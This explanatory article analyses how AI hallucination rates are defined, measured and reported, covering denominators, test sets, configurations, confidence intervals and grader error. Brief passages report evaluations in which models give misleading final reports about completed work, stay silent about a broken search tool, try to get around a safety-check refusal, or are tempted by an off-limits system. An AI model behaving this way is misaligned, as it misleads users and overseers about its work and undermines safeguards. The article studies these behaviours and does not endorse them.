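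The announcement doesn't give the accuracy itself, but it can be estimated. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the test's results page at the time, listed net scores of 44 and 43 for Astra at two slightly lower reasoning settings. If the score at the maximum setting was about the same, accuracy was close to 63%. That leaves 37% of questions without a correct answer, and 51% of 37% is about 19%. Subtracting 19 from 63 gives a net score of 44. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy would then have been about 59%.

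| Errors divided by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions not answered correctly (reported) | 92% | 51% | 45% |
| All questions (derived) | 38% | 19% | 50% |
| Questions attempted (derived, leaving out partially correct answers) | 39% | 23% | 41% |

The rate that Artificial Analysis was describing fell by 45%, so "half as much" slightly overstates the drop. The phrase is accurate for the share of all questions answered wrongly. However, the baseline was weak. Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

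GPT-5.6 Sol had a 92% hallucination rate on some very hard questions, although it answered more than half of them correctly and about 38% wrongly. Readers are likely to misread the 92% as the share of the model's answers that were false. A quick check is to add the hallucination rate to the accuracy. Here the sum is 151%, so the two can't be shares of the same total.

### High accuracy with a high rate

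By this measure, some of the most knowledgeable models have high hallucination rates. The current version of the test has different questions from the one Astra took in September. For this version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, both the highest of any model. The difference between the two figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. It did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate must be near 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

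At the other extreme is MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with the lowest hallucination rate on the September results page, at 1%. It can't have answered more than 1% of all questions wrongly, but a model of that size is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it probably declined nearly every question. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and give no useful answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their net score. The same model would have scored 0 in their original test, placing fourth among the 36 models.

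Models with low hallucination rates aren't always tiny. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates on the current version, at 4%. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither can have an accuracy above about 66%. Beyond that, the hallucination rate alone doesn't show how good they are. If Gemini 4 Carbon got 65% of the questions right, about 2% of its attempted answers were wrong, compared with about 14% if it got 20% right.

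In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in the AA-Omniscience test, 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), called this "over three times lower". But Jackson and colleagues report that Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly. From these figures, Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Among the questions each model attempted, excluding partially correct answers, Haiku got about 58% wrong and GPT-5 about 56%, so although Haiku was much better at not answering when it didn't know, the answers it gave were no more likely to be correct.

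Another difficulty is that the denominator changes from model to model. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is the 20 wrong answers divided by the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 40%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined. It still gets the same 20 wrong, but now there are only 30 questions it doesn't get right. Its hallucination rate rises to 67%, even though it gives more correct answers and no more wrong ones.

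A similar effect contributed to a rise in the figures for Anthropic's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% compared with 63.6%). By the formula above, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose much less, from 22.0% to 23.8%. If that share had stayed at 22.0%, the hallucination rate would still have risen to about 67%, because there were fewer questions that the model didn't answer correctly. The net scores were level because the extra right answers and the extra wrong ones cancelled out.

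### Which rate to use

Each of these denominators suits a different question, and the error rate calculated with any of them can improve in a way that doesn't help the reader.

| Errors divided by | The reader's question | How the rate can fall without making the model more useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | How likely is this particular statement to be false? | The model adds obvious true statements |
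| Answers | How likely is this whole reply to contain an error? | The model gives shorter answers and leaves out useful detail |
| All questions | How often will asking this model get me a false answer? | The model declines questions that it would have got right |
| Questions attempted | When the model does answer, how often is it wrong? | The model answers only the easiest questions |
| Questions not answered correctly | When the model lacks the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one instead of holding back? | The model declines more, even if it loses right answers by doing so |

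A claim-level rate is the fairest way to compare models whose answers differ in length, and it suits a reader who wants to take one date or dose from a long reply. But it is also the easiest rate to lower by adding trivial claims. An answer with ten claims, one of them false, has a rate of 10%. Adding ten trivial true claims lowers the rate to 5%, although the answer still contains the false claim.

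Someone who forwards whole replies to clients needs the response-level rate, because one serious mistake can make a memo worthless even if its other 30 statements are true.

For a public helpline whose callers will act on whatever they hear, the most important figure is probably the share of all questions answered wrongly, because it determines how many callers are misled. The helpline should also check accuracy, or it may buy a system that declines most questions. For a researcher who already has an answer on the screen, the relevant rate is the share of attempted questions answered wrongly, because the model has not declined.

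The rate Artificial Analysis uses is the least intuitive of the five, but useful to people who build systems around a model. A model that recognises when it doesn't know something can pass the question to a search tool or a person. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku may suit such systems for this reason, despite knowing relatively little. A developer with a good search tool might reasonably choose Haiku over a model that knew more than twice as many answers but guessed on most of the rest.

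## Which questions the model was tested on

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives two very different error rates for gpt-5-thinking. The model answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, but only 4.8% of its replies to typical ChatGPT prompts contained a major error. The SimpleQA questions are deliberately hard, and the model had to answer them from memory. For the ChatGPT prompts, it could search the web, and minor errors didn't count. Both rates are correct, but each applies only to the questions and conditions of its own test.

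A hallucination rate is specific to a test set (the questions or conversations the testers used), a definition of error and a configuration. The configuration includes the model's version, how long it reasons before replying, its tools and its instructions. Changing any of these can change the rate by a factor of several, even if the model stays the same.

### Three results for one model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had at least three results that a journalist could have called its hallucination rate. These figures no longer describe the newest model, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers Astra's successor, but they show how much such results can differ.

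| Test | What counts as an error | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark | Probably a false statement about the model's own abilities | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| AA-Omniscience, at maximum reasoning effort | A wrong answer, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 92% | 51% |
| OpenAI's test on conversations that users had flagged | Any factual error in a response | Shown only in a chart | Shown only in a chart |

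Astra did better than its predecessor on all three, but its reported hallucination rate was 4% in one source and 51% in another. The 51% comes from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and its unusual denominator makes it look much worse than the roughly 19% of questions that Astra answered wrongly.

News reports mostly quoted the low figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that Astra's "hallucination rate also fell from 12.2% to 4.2%", without saying which test the figures came from. The benchmark may not have measured how many of Astra's answers contain something false, but most readers would probably conclude that about one in 24 do.

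### What the 4.2% probably measures

The figures come from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists them in a table headed "Alignment", next to tests of whether the model stays within its permissions. The post doesn't define the benchmark. Elsewhere, though, OpenAI reports an evaluation in which Astra was "three times less likely" than its predecessor to misdescribe its own "capabilities and affordances". Affordances are what a model can do in its current setting, such as use particular tools. The post also mentions a "capability-hallucination evaluation".

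Dividing 12.2 by 4.2 gives 2.9, which fits "three times less likely". The benchmark therefore probably counts false statements that a model makes about itself. A chatbot would fail if it promised to send a reminder tomorrow when it has no way of doing so, or claimed to have listened to a recording it can't open. It would not fail for giving the wrong year for a battle, because that is a false statement about history.

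This is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI doesn't say that the two tests are the same, and the matching ratio could be a coincidence. A complaint quoted in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, also gives some reason to doubt it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, say the system card has "barely any details" about the internal hallucination benchmark. The card's section on hallucinations covers only the test on user-flagged conversations, so Reuel and Hardy may have taken that test to be the benchmark.

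If the 4.2% comes from a benchmark that covers only statements about the model's abilities, it is almost no evidence of how often Astra gets facts wrong. If it comes from the test on flagged conversations, it does count factual errors, but on unusually error-prone material, so the everyday rate is probably lower.

The low figure probably comes from a narrow test. A model that never makes false claims about its tools could score 0% on that test and still get half of all history questions wrong.

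Tests of similar behaviour can give quite different results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a coding test that counts misleading final reports, such as a false claim to have completed or checked something. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's. In another test, the models received a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool didn't work. Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. On three tests of whether a model misrepresents what it has done or can do, the improvement was threefold, fourfold and tenfold, so picking one of these as the general improvement in honesty would be almost arbitrary.

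### Conversations that had already gone wrong

The test on user-flagged conversations, by contrast, uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI removed identifying details and gave the conversations to the new models. It expects the error rates to be much higher than in ordinary use, and warns that they "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production".

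A chatbot's error rate can be much higher on conversations chosen because users flagged errors in them than in everyday use. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, an everyday error rate of 3%. Users flag 100 of those errors. The company reruns the same chatbot on those 100 conversations, and it makes an error in 60 of them. Its error rate on this test is 60%, twenty times its everyday rate.

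Flagged conversations aren't a fair sample of errors either. People report errors they notice, so a wrong football score probably has a better chance of getting into the test than a subtly wrong account of a tax rule. A model could therefore do better on the test while still making as many of the errors people miss.

OpenAI reports two measures on these conversations: whether the response contains any factual error, and whether it repeats the error that the user flagged. The second can improve without the first. For example, if a treaty was signed in 1848 and the old model said 1846, a new model that says 1847 hasn't repeated the error but is still wrong. According to OpenAI, Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

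The card's section on hallucinations has no other test, so it doesn't give an everyday rate for Astra. The same section of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, also lists only the flagged conversations. For some older models, OpenAI did publish results on prompts chosen to resemble normal use. In one such test, which used thousands of prompts according to Aigazine, 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses had a major error. That is much closer to an everyday rate, but it is an average over everything people ask ChatGPT. Someone who mostly asks about medieval land law should expect a higher rate.

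### Does a reduction on hard questions carry over?

Companies that test on hard questions often publish only the relative reduction, and there is a good argument for doing so. Hard questions raise the error rates of both the old and new models, so neither rate means much outside the test. But both models answer the same questions, and if the difficulty raises both rates by a similar factor, the ratio between them will be about the same as on ordinary questions. Hard questions also produce more errors to compare. A thousand ordinary questions might produce 20 errors from the old model and 10 from the new one, while a thousand hard ones might produce 400 and 200.

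The weak point is the assumption about a similar factor. Suppose that 5% of the questions people ask a chatbot are hard and the rest are routine, and that a new version improves only on the hard ones:

| Type of question | Share of ordinary use | Old error rate | New error rate | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 5% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Routine | 95% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| All questions | 100% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 26% |

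The company could truthfully announce that it had halved errors on hard questions, but ordinary users would see only about a quarter fewer errors. If the error rate on routine questions had also risen from 2% to 3.1%, ordinary users would have seen no improvement.

A hard test can also understate an improvement. If the new version cut errors from 40% to 36% on hard questions and from 2% to 0.5% on routine ones, the reduction would be 10% on the hard set and about 42% in ordinary use.

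The choice of questions can also favour the new model. Two equally good models might each get 10% of questions wrong, but on unrelated questions. If testers give the new model only the questions that the old one got wrong, it will get about 10% of them wrong. Compared with the old model's original answers, which were all wrong, that is a 90% reduction in errors, even though the new model is no better. The old model would get some of these questions right on a second try, so running it again would shrink the gap but probably wouldn't close it.

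OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful help. It says the poor results of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol were expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. It is unclear how much this affects Astra's hallucination results, because OpenAI says only that the flagged conversations came from users of "prior models". If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, the comparison favours Astra. If all the conversations came from models older than Sol, then Sol and Astra were both tested on other models' mistakes, which makes the comparison fairer.

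In published results, reductions vary between test sets. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts but 37.3% fewer on user-flagged conversations. Both sets are hard, so the reduction in ordinary use could differ from either figure by even more.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison, though for a different model. On flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's responses contained a factual error 3% less often than GPT-5.4's, and its individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct". (Taken literally, this means at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI may have meant that 23% fewer claims were false.) But in a separate test on prompts representative of normal ChatGPT use, GPT-5.5 fabricated more facts than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

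OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.5 were mixed, but they don't show that the model got better on hard conversations and worse on ordinary ones. OpenAI suspects that some of the facts flagged as fabricated were false alarms caused by removing personal details from the conversations, presumably because a reply can look invented once the details it relied on are gone. The two tests also define errors differently, since the one on representative prompts was designed to detect deceptive behaviour.

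A relative reduction on a hard set is more informative than either of the two rates it is calculated from. It is decent evidence that the new model is better on questions of that kind, and weaker evidence about everything else.

### When the test itself changes

Testers often have to replace saturated questions, which nearly every strong model gets right and which therefore no longer help tell the models apart. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience without the saturated questions from the first version. Most models now have lower net scores, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in questions and not to any decline in the models.

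The change affects the test's figures differently. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. The testers then remove 30 easy questions that it had answered correctly.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 100 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 43% |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | 20% | 29% |
| Net score | 40 | 14 |
| Hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it | 50% | 50% |

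Removing questions the model answered correctly doesn't change the hallucination rate, because the rate's denominator excludes correct answers. The other figures all get worse, although the model would answer every remaining question as before. In practice the hallucination rate would also change a little, because some models had presumably got some of the saturated questions wrong.

Comparing a new model's score on the new version with an old model's score on the old version mixes the change in the model with the change in the questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% on the earlier questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 79% on the current ones. Since the current questions are harder on average, the difference of about 12 points probably understates the improvement. If the newer model had scored a few points lower than the older one, a reader might have concluded that its knowledge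 had declined even though it had improved.

Public questions can also end up in a model's training text, which would make the model look more knowledgeable than it is. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' net scores on public and private questions. The average difference was 0.2 points, with slightly lower scores on the public questions, so leaked answers don't seem to have helped.

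Changing the documents can affect a model's hallucination rate much more than dropping easy questions. Vectara, a company that sells software for searching and summarising documents, runs a well-known leaderboard of how often models add unsupported statements to a summary. The original test used mostly short documents, and the best models had rates of around 1%. In November 2025 Vectara introduced a set of about 7,700 articles, many of them much longer, in areas such as law, medicine and finance. GPT-5 had a rate of 1.4% on the old documents and more than 10% on the new ones.

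The old figure depended on the documents being short, so it didn't prove that GPT-5 rarely hallucinates. The new figure applies to summaries of material like Vectara's and isn't GPT-5's everyday rate either. Summarizing a two-paragraph email, for example, is probably closer to the old test.

Smaller changes to a test can affect the results as well. In September 2026, OpenAI reran several of its alignment tests with what it called "slightly updated versions". One of them measures how often a model tries to get around a refusal from an automatic safety check. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 5% in the original test and 7.3% in the new one, an increase of nearly half. This isn't a hallucination test, but there is no reason to think hallucination tests are unaffected by such changes.

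### Web search and other settings

Whether a model can search the web often matters more than which version it is. OpenAI's December 2025 figures cover both settings for two models:

| Share of answers with an error | Without search | With search | Reduction from search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 12.0% | 6.1% | 49% |

GPT-5.1 with search made fewer errors than GPT-5.2 without it. Most of GPT-5.2's advantage over GPT-5.1 probably came from making better use of search results.

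A hallucination rate measured without search is a poor guide to a product that searches, and vice versa. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA test what a model can recall without search and whether it declines to answer when it can't. Their results are useful to a developer who plans to run the model offline, but a ChatGPT user with search switched on will probably get fewer wrong answers to the same questions.

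Search can also fail, as it does in OpenAI's test with the unavailable search tool. A model that normally looks things up may then answer from memory without telling the user. GPT-6 Astra did this a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the system card gives the actual rates only in a chart. If Sol had failed to tell the user in half of the cases, for example, Astra would have failed to in one in 20.

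The size of the improvement also depends on reasoning effort. On the flagged conversations, OpenAI found that Astra's improvements were "particularly pronounced at very low latency and reasoning settings", which produce the quickest replies. People who already let the model reason at length should expect a smaller improvement than people who want an instant answer.

The configuration in a test may not be one that customers use. In a note under the tables in its launch post, OpenAI describes the scores as "the maximum at any effort". For an error rate, this presumably means the lowest rate that the model achieved at any setting. OpenAI adds that it ran the tests in its research environment or through its interface for developers, and that ChatGPT may respond slightly differently because its instructions and tools differ. The baseline in the tables, GPT-5.6 Sol, also differs slightly from the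 version that most people had been using in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

Some of these differences can make the model look worse than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI tested Astra for deception without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent it, so Astra may deceive less in ChatGPT than it did in the tests.

### Errors in answers about the news

Independent tests avoid some of these problems when they use tasks that people actually give chatbots. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant had separated opinion from fact.

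The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, which was seriously wrong in 31% of answers, so the 45% figure is not a hallucination rate. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers. These included outdated information as well as invented details, so 20% is an upper limit on the share with a serious hallucination, at least by their standard.

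The rate also differed widely between products. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any of the other three assistants, largely because of poor sourcing. The 45% average is therefore too low for Gemini and too high for the others.

The 20% is close to OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's free version at the time. OpenAI found a major error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers to typical prompts. The similarity is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's test, but it may be a coincidence, because the broadcasters averaged over four assistants, asked only about news, and had journalists judge the answers instead of a grading model. News is also difficult for a chatbot because the right answer can change overnight.

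The broadcasters collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, and the products have changed a lot since. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, and a year later free users had GPT-5.6 Luna. The study is still good evidence that assistants with web access made frequent errors about the news in mid-2025. It doesn't show how often they make such errors now, and its results can't be updated with the reductions OpenAI has since announced, because those were measured on different questions.

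A newer test from Artificial Analysis applies a stricter standard to professional work. It is a version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Since version 1.1, graders have checked every document a model produces against the task's sources. A document with a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a client would judge a memo, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model hallucinates often, because a model can also lose credit for accurate but incomplete work.

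## How sure the figure is

A hallucination rate can be wrong even if the test questions suit the reader's purpose. A small test can produce a lucky result, and a grader can miss errors or flag good answers. Sometimes a company runs the same test twice and gets different figures.

### Small tests

Suppose an old model makes errors in 24 of 300 answers and its successor in 12 of 300, so the error rate halves from 8% to 4%. The 300 questions are only a sample of those the testers could have asked, and another 300 would probably have given different counts. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, given the size of the test.

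To calculate one, a reader first needs the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

**standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of answers)**

For the new model, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 300), or 1.1 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 1.8% to 6.2%. This formula slightly overstates the precision when errors are few. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 2.3% to 6.9%.

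The relative reduction is much less certain, because both rates contribute chance error to it. The usual method works with the ratio of the two rates, here 0.5, and calculates a factor from the counts:

**factor = exp(1.96 × √(1/12 − 1/300 + 1/24 − 1/300)) ≈ 1.96**

Dividing and multiplying 0.5 by this factor gives ratios of 0.25 and 0.98, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 2% to 75%. The new model might make a quarter as many errors as the old one, or nearly as many. Larger tests narrow the range:

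| Errors, old → new | Answers per model | Interval for the new rate | Interval for the relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 → 12 | 300 | 2.3% to 6.9% | 2% to 75% |
| 240 → 120 | 3,000 | 3.4% to 4.8% | 38% to 60% |
| 2,400 → 1,200 | 30,000 | 3.8% to 4.2% | 47% to 53% |

Ten times as many answers make the interval for the rate only about a third as wide.

In the smallest test, the old model's interval is 5.4% to 11.6%, which overlaps with the new model's. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. The interval for the difference itself is 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points, which just excludes zero.

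### Comparing answers question by question

If both models answered the same questions, testers can learn more from the same 300 answers. Suppose both models got the same ten questions wrong. The old model then got 14 wrong that the new one got right, and the reverse happened on two questions. The models did equally well on the other 284.

If the models were equally good, each of the 16 questions on which they differ would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would happen about 0.4% of the time. The interval for the reduction narrows from 2–75% to 21–68%.

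Miller recommends this paired method wherever it is practical, since models tend to get the same questions wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang showing that the method can be several times more powerful than comparing averages. But readers can't use it if they have only the two published rates. They also need to know how many questions each model got wrong that the other got right.

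### Errors that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the answers are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller took this into account, the standard error on DROP was three times as large, the same as for a test with a ninth as many independent questions.

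Claim-level hallucination rates have the same problem when false claims cluster in the same answers. A rate from 3,000 claims may be little more certain than a rate from 300 separate claims if the 3,000 claims come from 300 answers.

Published intervals are often too narrow for reasons like this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correct intervals would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

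Many reports give no interval. *evalci* (2026) introduces a free program for calculating intervals from question-by-question results. It reports that the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models do. Scores vary between runs because models choose their words partly at random. Asking every question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but it doesn't make up for having too few questions.

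### When a test finds no errors

If a model makes no errors in n answers, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the result were certain. The rule of three is more sensible here. It puts the upper limit for the true error rate at about 3 ÷ n, which is 1% for 300 answers.

The rule follows from multiplying probabilities. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of giving 300 answers without an error. A higher error rate makes an error-free result less likely, so 1% is roughly the highest rate that isn't ruled out at the usual 5% cut-off.

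*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests of harmful replies, but the arithmetic is the same for hallucinations. A model that gives a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a test with 313 prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

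Medical researchers have a similar problem when they find no side effects in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for them. Thoroughness matters for hallucinations too. If a grader catches only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.25%, compared with 1% for a grader that catches every error.

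*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% doesn't establish that there were no errors unless the developer also gives the denominator and explains the rounding. For example, one error in 300 answers is 0.33%, which rounds to 0%, and the true rate could then be as high as about 1.6%.

The rule also applies only to questions like those in the test. In one security test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked an off-limits system that OpenAI had planted as a temptation. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't show the model would respect every limit in real-world settings.

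### When the grader makes mistakes

More questions reduce sampling error, but they do nothing about a grader that makes mistakes. Suppose a grader catches 80% of the answers that contain errors and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones. The old model's true error rate is 8%, and the new model's is 2%. Per 1,000 answers, the grader would find:

| | Old model | New model | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
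| Answers that really contain an error | 80 | 20 | 75% |
| Errors the grader catches | 64 | 16 | 75% |
| Good answers it flags by mistake | 28 | 29 | |
| Errors reported | 92 | 45 | 50% |

The published rates would be 9.2% and 4.5%, so a true reduction of 75% would look like about 50%. Nearly two thirds of the new model's reported errors would be false alarms.

If the grader misses a fifth of the errors, both rates fall by a fifth and the relative reduction stays at 75%. But false alarms add almost the same amount to both rates, which raises the lower one by a much larger proportion. With this grader, a model that never made an error would still have a reported rate of 3%.

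As a formula:

**reported rate = true rate × share of errors caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good answers flagged**

Rearranging it gives an estimate of the true rate:

**true rate = (reported rate − share of good answers flagged) ÷ (share of errors caught − share of good answers flagged)**

For the new model, the corrected rate is (4.54 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or 2%. The two shares, 3% and 80%, come from a sample of answers that people have also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Epidemiologists have used it since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests.

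That sample's own chance error can be large. Suppose people judged 100 answers to be good and the grader flagged three of them. The grader's true false alarm rate could be from about 1% to 8%. If the false alarm rate is 1%, the new model's corrected error rate is 4.5% instead of 2%. If the false alarm rate is 4.5%, nearly all the reported errors could be false alarms. Lee and colleagues calculate intervals that include both sources of uncertainty. Intervals that leave out the grader's uncertainty are too narrow.

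A grader can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models both make errors in 5% of their answers, but the newer one writes more persuasively, so the grader catches 80% of the old model's errors and only 60% of the new one's. If the grader never marks a correct answer as wrong, the reported rates would be 4% and 3%. That looks like a 25% reduction, although both models have the same true error rate.

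Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this kind. On maths questions, two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but one grader's raw scores put them 4.6 points apart, with the wrong model ahead. On biology questions, the same grader did little better than chance at judging one model's answers but much better at judging the other's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them can make the comparison worse, so Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each model.

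### How good graders are

OpenAI disclosed one figure about the grader behind its GPT-5 results on typical ChatGPT prompts. People who independently checked claims the grader had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time on whether the claims were factual. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

The agreement figure is useful, but it doesn't separate errors the grader missed from correct claims it marked wrong. If 5% of claims are false, a grader that approves every claim is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. The 25% disagreement is also far larger than the 4.5% of claims that the grader marked wrong for gpt-5-thinking. The human reviewers might therefore have arrived at a very different rate, unless OpenAI gave them unusually difficult claims to check. The comparison between models is probably more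 reliable than the rates, since OpenAI used the same grader for all of them.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives the fuller breakdown for a model that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

| Share of all answers | People judged it correct | People judged it incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader judged it correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader judged it incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader and people agreed on 88.3% of answers. The grader caught 97% of the errors but also flagged 15% of the good answers, often because they were correct but not specific enough. People found an error rate of 28%, while the grader reported 38%. If the grader flagged good answers just as often for a model with a true error rate of 2%, it would report about 17%.

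A newer grader, which combines GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and can search the web, also raised many false alarms. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. The paper's averages imply that the grader caught about 77% of the false claims and wrongly flagged about 27% of the true ones.

These figures aren't suitable for use in the correction formula for other claims. When Wilde and colleagues used the grader on GPT-5.5's answers to 3,135 prompts, it marked only 0.85% of the claims false. It couldn't have marked so few false if it had flagged a quarter of all true claims, so the claims in the smaller test were presumably much harder to judge.

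The grader found a false claim in 8.9% of GPT-5.5's answers and 41.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's. With so many prompts, sampling error is only about one percentage point for GPT-5.5. The bigger concern is that GPT-5.5 was partly grading itself, and it may be worse at detecting mistakes that it would also make. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but measuring what share of false claims the grader catches in each model's answers would show how much of the gap is real.

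Some of the grader's apparent false alarms may also have been correct. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the grader had marked false and other experts had marked true. They found that in 60% of cases the grader was right or the claim was ambiguous. One of these claims said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

The experts also often disagreed with each other, mostly because some applied the standard more strictly than others. For example, one claim began with "most states", and reasonable people can disagree about how much evidence that needs. The experts' agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

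Experts can also be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid among them some claims whose status was already known, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI systems that disputed the existing verdicts.

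*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports a similar result for summaries. When people rechecked cases where AI graders disagreed with the original human labels, they judged that 83% of the cases on one set and 73% on another contained a hallucination. The AI graders were more accurate when measured against the revised labels. OpenAI's observation that its grader caught errors people had missed is therefore plausible, although OpenAI hasn't published the cases.

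### Figures that change after publication

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra showed how much a reduction in hallucinations can depend on which test run a company reports. The post gave two rates on an internal hallucination benchmark, which probably covers only false statements about the model's own abilities. Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found that both rates changed on launch day, 3 September 2026, and that OpenAI had restored the original figures by the following evening.

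| | Original figures, later restored | Figures at 5:20 p.m. on launch day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% |
| Difference | 8.0 points | 7.4 points |
| Relative reduction | 66% | 79% |
| Remaining rate | About 1 in 24 | 1 in 50 |

The difference in percentage points shrank slightly, while the relative reduction rose from 66% to 79%. Astra's remaining rate fell by more than half.

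OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. Noise of a few points could reasonably explain small changes to a score of 60%, but it is large compared with a rate of 4.2%. If each original rate could be off by two points in either direction, the reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 85%.

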